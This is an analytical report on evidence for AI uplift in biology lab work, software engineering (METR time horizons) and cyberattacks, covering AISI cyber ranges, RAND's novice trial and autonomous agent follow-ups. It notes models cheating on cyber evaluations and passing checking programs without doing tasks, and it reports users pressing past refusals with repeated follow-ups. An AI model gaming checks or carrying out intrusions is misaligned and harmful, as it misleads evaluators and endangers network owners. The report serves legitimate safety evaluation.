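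With groups this small, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. Laboratory tests confirmed the protein for only three people with o1 and two without. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, so nobody did the work entirely alone.

The pilot was more useful for what the observers saw. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling participants to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this, but participants then complained that its long answers slowed the work down. Many also found spoken and video help distracting and went back to text, even though video might seem the best way to teach a physical skill.

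Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that trials like this should focus on describing how AI changes what people do, and should not depend on statistical significance, because people and circumstances vary too much. Their observations explain failures that a success rate would hide. But variation between people is the usual reason for running a larger randomised trial, and watching ten people closely can't show how many more would succeed with AI.

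### Can newer models make the decisions?

Laboratory work requires people to interpret messy results and decide what to try next, and a novice would need a model's help with both. Until recently, most tests of models left these skills out. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine laboratory tasks in which a model must interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that older tests use charts and images chosen for scientific papers, whereas everyday results are often ambiguous or contradictory. According to DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese news report, the tasks come from real experiments at Ligo, an enzyme-design company, and include microscope images and instrument readings. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, but that models still fall short in some areas.

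Deciding what to do next appears to be harder for models than interpreting what has already happened. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a test from the company Gamow Labs, covers 20 real decisions that laboratories faced in drug discovery and genomics research. (It is unrelated to LAB-Bench, the older set of questions that Zhang and colleagues used.) Five agents received the records from each case and had to choose the next step, and the company marked their choices against the laboratory's actual decision. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, while the other three met between 18% and 30%.

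Across all five agents, the pass rate was 47% on criteria that required saying what something was, but only 21% on those that required choosing or ranking. Thirteen criteria concerned which experiment should come first, and no agent met any of them.

The agents often had the knowledge they needed but did not use it. Reilly and colleagues retested GPT-6 Astra on five decisions that every agent had got wrong, adding one sentence for each that pointed to evidence it already had without stating the answer. Astra then got all five right. In one case, four of the five agents had designed the right experiment but ranked it second. When a hint told Astra to rank first whichever experiment could distinguish a cause from a bystander, its score on that task rose from 4 to 15 out of 20.

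An experienced biologist might give a hint like that without thinking, but a novice would not know that the model needed one. This fits the finding in Anthropic's trials that people with more expertise get more out of the same model. The hint experiment was very small, though, with one run per task, and whoever wrote the hints already knew the answers.

It is also hard to know how good 41% is, because Gamow Labs' announcement includes no score for human scientists and a laboratory's actual decision is not always the only sensible one. The company also sells tasks of this kind, so it has an interest in showing that models need them. For misuse, the larger problem is that the tasks test decisions about new research. Someone repeating a published procedure has fewer open-ended choices to make, so the scores may understate how useful models are to that person.

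*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes two other tests that OpenAI reports for its newest model. In OpenAI's own test, the model predicts the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments from seven academics. In the test from Sequitur Research, it carries out as much as it can of a laboratory workflow in simulation. Neither test involves a novice, and the simulated workflow leaves out the physical work that the Active Site participants struggled with.

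### The trials that are still missing

By early December 2026, nobody had published a completed bench trial of novices using 2026 models. In November, Rodriguez and colleagues still described such trials as something for the future. The best controlled evidence therefore concerns models that were more than a year old, and at least some of their mistakes have since disappeared. Active Site plans to repeat its study as models improve.

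Luca Righetti, who helped run the trial and works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has explained why trials lag so far behind new models. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, while a trial needs many weeks in the laboratory and much longer to prepare. This one took a team of four more than a year.

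Righetti sees a shortage of skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with $2.9 million for LAB-Bench and an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test. Adding another model to an existing trial costs little extra. He suggests running large trials about twice a year and using them to check whether the quick tests done before each release measure the right thing. This would work only if a company could tighten its safeguards after a bad result, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do. Since safeguards take months to build, he also wants companies to develop them before a trial shows they are needed.

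Righetti does not know whether trials like this one overestimate or underestimate the help people would get in real life. They may overestimate it because participants had a safe laboratory stocked with equipment and materials, and did not have to join the separate tasks into one continuous project. They may underestimate it because participants could work only during their sessions, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to ask a model what had gone wrong. A determined person with more time might learn to use the models better, or use software that other people had built around them.

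Trials with experts at the bench are also missing. Anthropic's trials with PhD biologists, described in the previous section, tested only planning on paper. The closest laboratory result comes from OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), in which changes proposed by GPT-5 made a standard DNA procedure 79 times more efficient. This is good evidence that a model can suggest useful changes to bench work, but OpenAI did not compare people who had AI with people who didn't.

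Experts could gain more from AI than novices because they already have the manual skills and can catch a model's mistakes. They could also gain less, because they already know most of the information it provides. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, since these will be harder to run than the one with novices. Experts are harder to recruit, success is harder to define when the work is new, and research that could also be used for weapons needs closer oversight.

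## How much software work can models do without a person?

Software work requires no manual skill. A model with terminal access can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again, so the person who asked for the program may never need to understand it. The best-known measure of how much models can do on their own is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes.

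### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts by timing how long people take to do tasks. Until November 2026, it used 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with written instructions and a program that checks the result. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, and then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. This gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.

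METR then gives a model the same instructions and some tools, and lets it attempt each task six times without help. Staff check suspicious runs, because models sometimes satisfy the checking program without doing the task. Finally, METR fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people took, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the result measures how difficult a task is, and that models are typically several times faster than people at tasks they complete. People often misread the result as the time a model can work without supervision. The people METR times know nothing about a project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less.

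### Reading the curve

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the formula behind METR's original figures:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success, and t is the time a person takes to do the task. The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. On the right, α reflects how good the model is overall, and β reflects how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. Doubling the length of a task adds 1 to log₂(t), so each doubling multiplies the odds of success by the same factor.

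At a 50% chance of success the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so log₂(t) = α/β. At 80% the odds are 4 and their logarithm is 1.386, so log₂(t) = (α − 1.386)/β. The 80% horizon is 1.386/β doublings shorter than the 50% horizon.

OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, makes a good example. A forum post by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's original estimates of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and only 25 minutes at 80%. The first is about 5.5 times the second, or 2.45 doublings, which makes β about 0.565. Each doubling of task length thus multiplied GPT-5's odds of success by about 0.57. The formula then gives its chance of success at any length:

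| Time a person takes | GPT-5's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

The 80% horizon is so much shorter than the 50% horizon because GPT-5's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. It sometimes completed tasks that would take a person all day, but failed one in ten of those that would take ten minutes. If β, which sets how steeply the rate falls, had been twice as large, the 80% horizon would have been nearly an hour.

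The same curve would put GPT-5's 99% horizon at about 30 seconds, but that estimate is unreliable. One of the original METR paper's main authors estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks of each length, almost none of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would come out as zero.

A model with a 50% success rate overall may still succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who can keep retrying would eventually complete many of the mixed tasks, but retrying would help little with those the model always fails.

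### A tenfold increase each year

These are some of METR's estimates for leading models:

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
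| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the others come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which revised the task set in January 2026. The revision raised GPT-5's estimated horizon from about 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes.

By May 2026 METR's tasks had become too easy for the best models, and it warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. On 20 November it published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the update found recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that the best models can complete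 is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10).

METR first estimated in March 2025 that the length of tasks models can complete was doubling every seven months, or growing a little over threefold a year. Its January revision found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The new figure, about 110 days, falls between the two. Growth has clearly been faster since 2023, but the exact rate depends on the tasks and the starting date.

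Even people who study these trends professionally have underestimated them. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By March she thought this forecast was much too conservative. The November result, about a 40-hour working week, is already near the top of her original range.

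If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow from 40 hours to 167, a month of full-time work, in about seven and a half months. METR's original paper projected that milestone for 2030. A month-long horizon would be hard to interpret, though, because METR's earlier tasks were all self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve colleagues, changing instructions and feedback from a manager.

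### How precise are the estimates?

The data are weakest for long tasks. In the January task set, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks thought to take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. If those estimates are wrong, the measured horizons of the strongest models would be wrong too, and so might the measured recent acceleration.

METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, even when it comes from a few attempts or a guess. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed much more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, because someone who gives up after five hours shows that the task can take longer than that. A systematic error as large as the usual difference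 between one person and another would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon would become 17 or 92 hours.

The doubling time is more robust because an error that changes all task times by the same factor cancels out. If every task took twice as long as METR thought, every model's horizon would double and the growth rate would stay the same. An error that grows with task length would not cancel, and METR may have introduced one by, for instance, giving its hardest tasks to its best people, who finished them unusually quickly. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

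Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, instead criticize the assumption in METR's formula that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. They dropped that assumption and used the results of 26 models to estimate how difficulty changes with human time. Tasks that take people half an hour were barely harder for models than tasks that take two minutes, but difficulty rose fairly steadily outside that range. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their version also predicted results that weren't used in the fitting better than METR's formula did.

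Between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, the best models crossed most of that flat stretch, so the trend for those years probably exaggerates how fast they improved. The leading models are now far beyond that stretch. Nguyen and Fithian accept that measured horizons have grown exponentially and object only to treating every doubling as equal progress. Their objection makes it harder to say how much better one model is than another, but it doesn't explain away the increase in horizons from minutes to days.

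### What happens when nobody can mark the answer automatically?

A program could check the answers to all 228 tasks, but much real work can't be checked that way. In the November update, METR added tasks that depend more on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

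Training is a likely explanation. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well for code and mathematics, where a computer can check thousands of attempts quickly. It is harder to apply to decisions such as which research project to start, because the results may take months to arrive and experts may disagree about them. Agents showed a similar weakness in the previous section's laboratory tests, where they were much better at identifying something than at choosing what to do next.

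METR's main test favours the kind of work that models are trained on. The original paper points out that any task a program can grade can also be used for training, so benchmark scores will tend to exceed performance on ordinary work. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people assess their work as a whole than when a program runs a set of tests. Code can pass every test and still be badly organised, undocumented or hard for anyone else to maintain.

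The horizon also varies greatly by field. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. These comparisons are about a year old, and the figures have surely risen since. A model that can do a week of programming may still have a far shorter horizon for other work, even on the same computer.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the horizon greatly overstates what models can do, even in technical work. He compares the horizons predicted from models' benchmark scores with data OpenAI and Google have released on how models handle real tasks inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the predicted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. He puts the predicted horizon for the best model available on 1 September at 26.7 hours,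 which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

A gap that large is a reason to be careful about applying METR's figures to an ordinary office, though several things probably exaggerate it. Bad tasks make a high success rate much harder to reach, and if more than a fifth of the jobs that employees give a model were impossible, no model could reach 80%. The two kinds of horizon may also measure task length differently. An employee who knows a system well might take 15 minutes over a repair that would take one of METR's contractors two hours, so the same success would count as a much shorter task. And Naam's predictions for the newest models are extrapolations from other benchmarks, not measurements by METR.

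METR's contractors may be the better comparison for misuse, because someone breaking into a stranger's network also starts without inside knowledge. The weakness in judgement matters more for some crimes than others. A program can check whether a stolen password works, but it can't easily tell whether the victim has become suspicious.

### Does AI make programmers faster?

Time horizons describe models working alone, but most programmers work alongside them. In METR's first trial of this arrangement, with data from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer when they used AI tools. The tools in that trial are now several generations old.

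METR started a second trial in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they don't trust the results. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, even part of the time. The people who benefit most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would tend to underestimate the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who signed up. Some participants ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

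The refusals are some evidence that AI saves time, because people seldom insist on keeping a tool that wastes their time. But people can misjudge how much time it saves, and they may also like AI because it makes the work less tiring.

In November 2026, METR tried a design that avoids the problem by giving every participant AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) reports a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which is extra training that adapts an existing model. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight, which METR describes as a 1.8-fold speed-up.

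That is a large improvement between two models released within the same year, but it doesn't show how either compares with no AI. If Opus 4.6 slowed people down, Fable 5 may only have returned them to their normal speed. That seems unlikely, given how many developers now refuse to work without AI, but the pilot cannot rule it out. The pilot also used a single task with an unusually clear goal, since anyone can see at once whether a script runs faster.

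### Who writes the code in AI laboratories?

Anthropic says in a securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of its code in September (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, October 2026). It also says that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, and that engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line.

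Google DeepMind's figures seem to show more reliance on people. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that AI writes most of the company's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still need a person to steer or contribute.

Anthropic's figure measures how much of the code AI writes, while Google DeepMind's measures whether a person has to get involved. Suppose a programmer asks for a change of 100 lines, the model writes them, and the programmer rewrites five to fix a mistake. If every change went like this, AI would write 95% of the final code, but every change would need a person. Both companies' statements could therefore be true of a single company at the same time. Anthropic may also have handed over more of its work than Google DeepMind has, but we can't tell from these two numbers.

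The amount of code a company produces is a poor measure of what it achieves. When code takes less effort to write, people ask for more of it, including programs that would not have been worth writing before. In July 2026, when Anthropic was reporting an eightfold increase in the code each contributor merged per day, Thomas Kwa of METR calculated that coding agents had plausibly made individual researchers more than twice as productive. He based this estimate on standard economic assumptions and did not measure the researchers' work.

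METR also spent 11 weeks at Anthropic examining whether AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's main finding that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

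Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Still, a doubling is far smaller than a 45-fold increase in code. The two figures have different starting points, but the contrast suggests that writing code was only one of the limits on progress. People still have to choose what to build, wait for experiments to finish and decide what the results mean.

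### What should count as automated?

Under a stricter definition, a task is automated only if a person can hand it over, leave it alone until it is finished and use the result after no more than a quick check. AI writes 90% of the code at Anthropic, but the share of work that is automated in this stricter sense is unknown and probably smaller. Google DeepMind's figure, which comes closer to this definition, is that about 12% of code changes needed no steering or contribution from a person.

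The time a model saves depends on its success rate and on how long its work takes to check. Suppose a model succeeds half the time at a task that takes a person two hours, and the person redoes every failure by hand. If checking takes 20 minutes, the person spends an average of 20 + 0.5 × 120 = 80 minutes, a third less than without the model. If checking takes an hour, the average is 120 minutes and the model saves no time. Longer tasks usually take longer to check and can fail in more complicated ways, which is one reason why doubling the time horizon doesn't double the amount of work people can hand over.

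The researcher who wrote METR's original paper suggests that where mistakes are serious and hard to spot, a model may have to succeed at least 98% of the time to be worth using. A bank, for example, could not let an agent change its payment system if it succeeded only half the time, however long the tasks it could complete at that rate.

Many criminals can tolerate far more failure than companies can. They don't have to maintain the software for years or answer to customers when it breaks. A failed attempt may cost them only the price of running the model, and if it doesn't alert the victim, they can run the agent again. A model that is too unreliable for a company to leave unsupervised may therefore already be reliable enough for a criminal who needs it to work once.

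## Can people without hacking skill now carry out attacks?

In tests, the newest models can take over a simulated company network with no human help. But a randomised trial published in May 2026 found little clear evidence that AI enabled people with limited hacking skill to complete an attack. These results are compatible because the trial used chatbots from 2025, while the tests used agents from late 2026. What a beginner could do with a current agent is much less certain.

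### How far models get alone

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates time horizons for hacking much as METR does for software, but mainly at an 80% success rate. The tasks, described in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, are self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

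In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year, for models released since late 2024. Leaving out any single model keeps the newer estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The choice of starting date can matter more. According to The Decoder, Lyptus Research, a separate group, found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024.

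Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did far better than either AISI trend predicted. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. Doubling every 4.7 months would have raised that to about 40 minutes by April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But Mythos Preview completed every task of eight hours or more on every attempt. Sonnet 4.5 was not the strongest model of its time, so this comparison makes the jump look somewhat larger than it was. Only six tasks were that long, too few to show whether a faster trend has begun.

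AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, to keep results comparable over time. Because of this limit, its results understate what the models can do. Lyptus found that raising the token limit from two million to ten million increased GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours.

A real break-in takes many linked steps. AISI tests AI models on such attacks in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. Its best-known range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that an expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

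*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on its first two ranges, compares models on a budget of ten million tokens. GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens increased the steps completed by up to 59%. The larger budget costs money (about $85 a run for Opus 4.6) but requires no technical skill from the person running the model.

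With the larger budget, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never completed the attack. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The Decoder reports that in AISI's July results, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the full simulation.

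These networks were easier targets than many real ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* notes that they had no active defenders and no penalties for setting off alarms. The attacks also started with the intruder already in the network. AISI had only two such ranges at the time, and a model can do well on one and get stuck on another. The first version of Mythos Preview could not finish the second, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, but the later version finished it in three of ten attempts. AISI has also found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, and undetected cheating could inflate scores.

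### A network with no planted way in

AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Unlike The Last Ones, it had no route deliberately left for an attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its fastest run took the five hours given in the headline and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, but typically took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

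Zero Energy had automatic security controls but nobody watching the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. The result is therefore better evidence about moving through a network than about breaking into one. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public versions might not do the same work.

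*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that the model succeeded in all of the firm's short network-attack tests but in only 52% of those on avoiding detection, a weakness that matters against active defenders. Astra was much better at attacking than GPT-5.6 Sol but hardly any better at avoiding detection, where Sol had scored 51%.

Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, meaning systems set up to resist attack. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's rating of its newest models as "Critical", a level that includes models able to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. AISI thinks the Zero Energy results support that rating. Irregular and AISI may mean different things by "hardened", and the accidental foothold made Zero Energy easier than its designers had planned.

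However, attackers don't always need to beat a well-defended target. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that recent AI-assisted attacks exploited only familiar weaknesses.

### What people achieved with chatbots

RAND ran its trial for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how 157 people, some of them novices and others with technical backgrounds, attempted three simulated attacks. Participants had eight hours. Half had access to AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they used as chatbots.

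Most differences in completion rates between people with and without AI were not statistically significant. Almost nobody in either group finished the harder attacks, so those attacks provide little evidence about AI's effect. The laboratory trial had the same limitation because it had few successes. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants.

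Aguirre and colleagues treat this as limited evidence that AI helps novices more than technical participants. It can't be stronger evidence because the estimates are too uncertain, as a hypothetical example shows. If 48% of 40 novices with AI succeeded, compared with 30% of 40 without it, the 95% confidence interval for that 18-point gap would run from about 3 points worse with AI to 39 points better. The 13-point difference between the novices' and technical participants' gains would be even less certain, with a margin of about 30 points either way if the technical groups were the same size. Technical participants may also have had less room to improve on an easy attack.

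Novices benefited most on the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" and suggest that AI gave beginners some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. This could matter for misuse even if few of them finished, because help with the first steps could increase the number of would-be hackers who persist long enough to do damage.

AI may also have saved time. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, and technical participants with AI were 1.4 times as fast as those without it, though neither difference was statistically significant. These figures could understate the benefit, because AI may have helped some slower people finish who would otherwise have failed, which would lower the AI group's average speed.

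Half of the participants with AI ran into refusals. Of those, 40% (about one in five of all participants with AI) had to follow up three or more times.

An older study, *CyberSecEval 3* (2024), had similar results. It tested whether Meta's Llama 3 helped novices and experts with hacking challenges, and found no significant gain in success rates and only marginal benefits for novices. Success rates varied so much between people that the study could have detected only a large effect.

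### The same challenges with an agent

After the trial, RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running the 4.6 versions of Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers put no meaningful hacking knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

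| | Trial with people | Follow-up with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Frontier models of 2025 | Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 (2026) |
| What the AI did | Gave advice | Ran the attack itself |
| Who wrote the prompts | Novices and technical volunteers | RAND researchers |
| Challenges | Three attacks | The same |
| Result on the harder attacks | Almost nobody finished in eight hours | Solved in under an hour each |

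Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. That is a reasonable inference, but no novices took part in the follow-up. The researchers had designed the challenges and knew what success looked like, even if they kept this out of their prompts. One model also used progress that another model had already made on a target, so at least one run was probably easier than a fresh attempt.

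### Why did the agents do so much better?

RAND reused its challenges, so we can rule out harder tasks in the trial as the reason why the results differed. But the model, its role and the person writing the prompts all changed at once, so we can't tell from the two studies how much each contributed.

AISI's tests isolate the effect of newer models fairly well. On The Last Ones, AISI kept the network and token budget the same and involved no people, and the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 with GPT-4o to 9.8 with Opus 4.6. Sonnet 4.5 came out as RAND's trial was starting, and even as an agent it was reliable only on tasks that took experts about 15 minutes. Agents built on the trial's models would therefore probably have struggled with the harder attacks too.

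A student hacking contest provides better evidence on the difference between an AI advising people and acting on its own. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 of the 95 contestants, who had 24 hours and an AI assistant to consult. The researchers also ran agents without human help on the same 17 new challenges. The best agent scored 4,900 of a possible 7,700 points, enough for second place, and cost $96 to run.

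Tang and colleagues found that people's vague prompts and missing context often held teams back more than limits in the models' reasoning did. Agents avoided this problem because they decided what to try next and could see the results. But the second-place agent was the best of twelve combinations of model and software, so a typical one did worse. Every agent design performed poorly with weaker models. Letting a model act seems to help very little until the model is good enough, after which it helps a great deal.

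The effect of refusals is harder to assess. In RAND's trial, people who asked more questions or got further had more chances to be refused, so comparing them with people who were never refused would be misleading. Some contestants in Tang and colleagues' study called refusals the most frustrating part of using AI, but the agents did not have the same difficulties on the same challenges. RAND's agents also finished their work using publicly available models. Refusals surely slowed people down but are unlikely to be the main reason for the difference.

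Safeguards may matter more for a novice today. OpenAI reports that its Astra model refuses 91.5% of requests in tests that try to get round its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A rate per request doesn't measure how many determined users eventually get help. But the refusals make results from models with safeguards off, such as those on Zero Energy, a poorer guide to what an ordinary customer could do.

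### Does the novice's own skill still matter?

There is better evidence that a beginner with an AI agent can succeed at all than that skill is irrelevant. The claim that skill is irrelevant is much stronger, because it means that a beginner and an expert with the same agent would succeed equally often.

Whether people without hacking skill can carry out an attack probably depends on the target. GPT-6.2 Astra breached Zero Energy every time, so an expert could not have raised its success rate there, though one might have made the attack faster or quieter. An expert can help more on targets where an agent alone succeeds half the time or never. Skill should therefore matter most on targets at the limit of what agents can do, and less on any given target as models improve.

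A larger contest suggests that skill still mattered a lot. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes NeuroGrid, a 72-hour event in which 120 teams with AI agents and 958 human-only teams attempted 36 challenges. Teams with AI solved more overall, but IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports sizeable gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less-skilled ones. RAND's trial found the opposite pattern. Neither result is strong, since RAND's was not statistically significant and the NeuroGrid teams chose whether to use AI.

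In Tang and colleagues' contest, experience with AI partly made up for a lack of hacking knowledge. Some people who knew little about security but had used AI a lot scored competitively, while others with moderate security knowledge and little AI experience solved few challenges. But the researchers measured AI experience by how many security challenges people said they had solved with AI, so the "AI experts" had also practised hacking. The result therefore doesn't show that knowing how to use AI now matters more than knowing how to hack.

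All of these tests also supply a target and a clear goal, whereas a criminal has to choose a victim, get into the network and find a way to profit. A novice may not realise that an agent has done something that will alert the defenders. Even so, at least one attacker with little skill has succeeded, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026).

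### A trial of novices with agents

There is little direct research on novices using hacking agents. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) followed an undergraduate with no hacking experience who used an agent to attempt challenges from a national competition, but a single case can't establish a success rate.

A better trial would randomly assign novices and experienced hackers to use the internet alone, a chatbot or an agent. The chatbot and the agent would run on the same current model, so any difference between them would come from letting the model act. Comparing novices with experts in the agent group would show whether skill still mattered. The trial should also test the agent on its own, as Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, using one standard prompt. Researchers could repeat the agent condition with safeguards on and off to measure the effect of refusals.

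Participants should start outside the network and have to plan the attack themselves. The network would need defenders who can notice an intrusion and respond, and an attack should count as successful only if it achieves its goal before they stop it. Otherwise, the trial might not test the skills that agents seem worst at.

Such a trial would have to be large. If about half of the participants succeeded, it would need roughly 100 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a 20-point gap between novices and experts with agents. Testing whether agents help novices more than experts would take roughly 200 people in each of four groups, about five times as many in total as RAND had.

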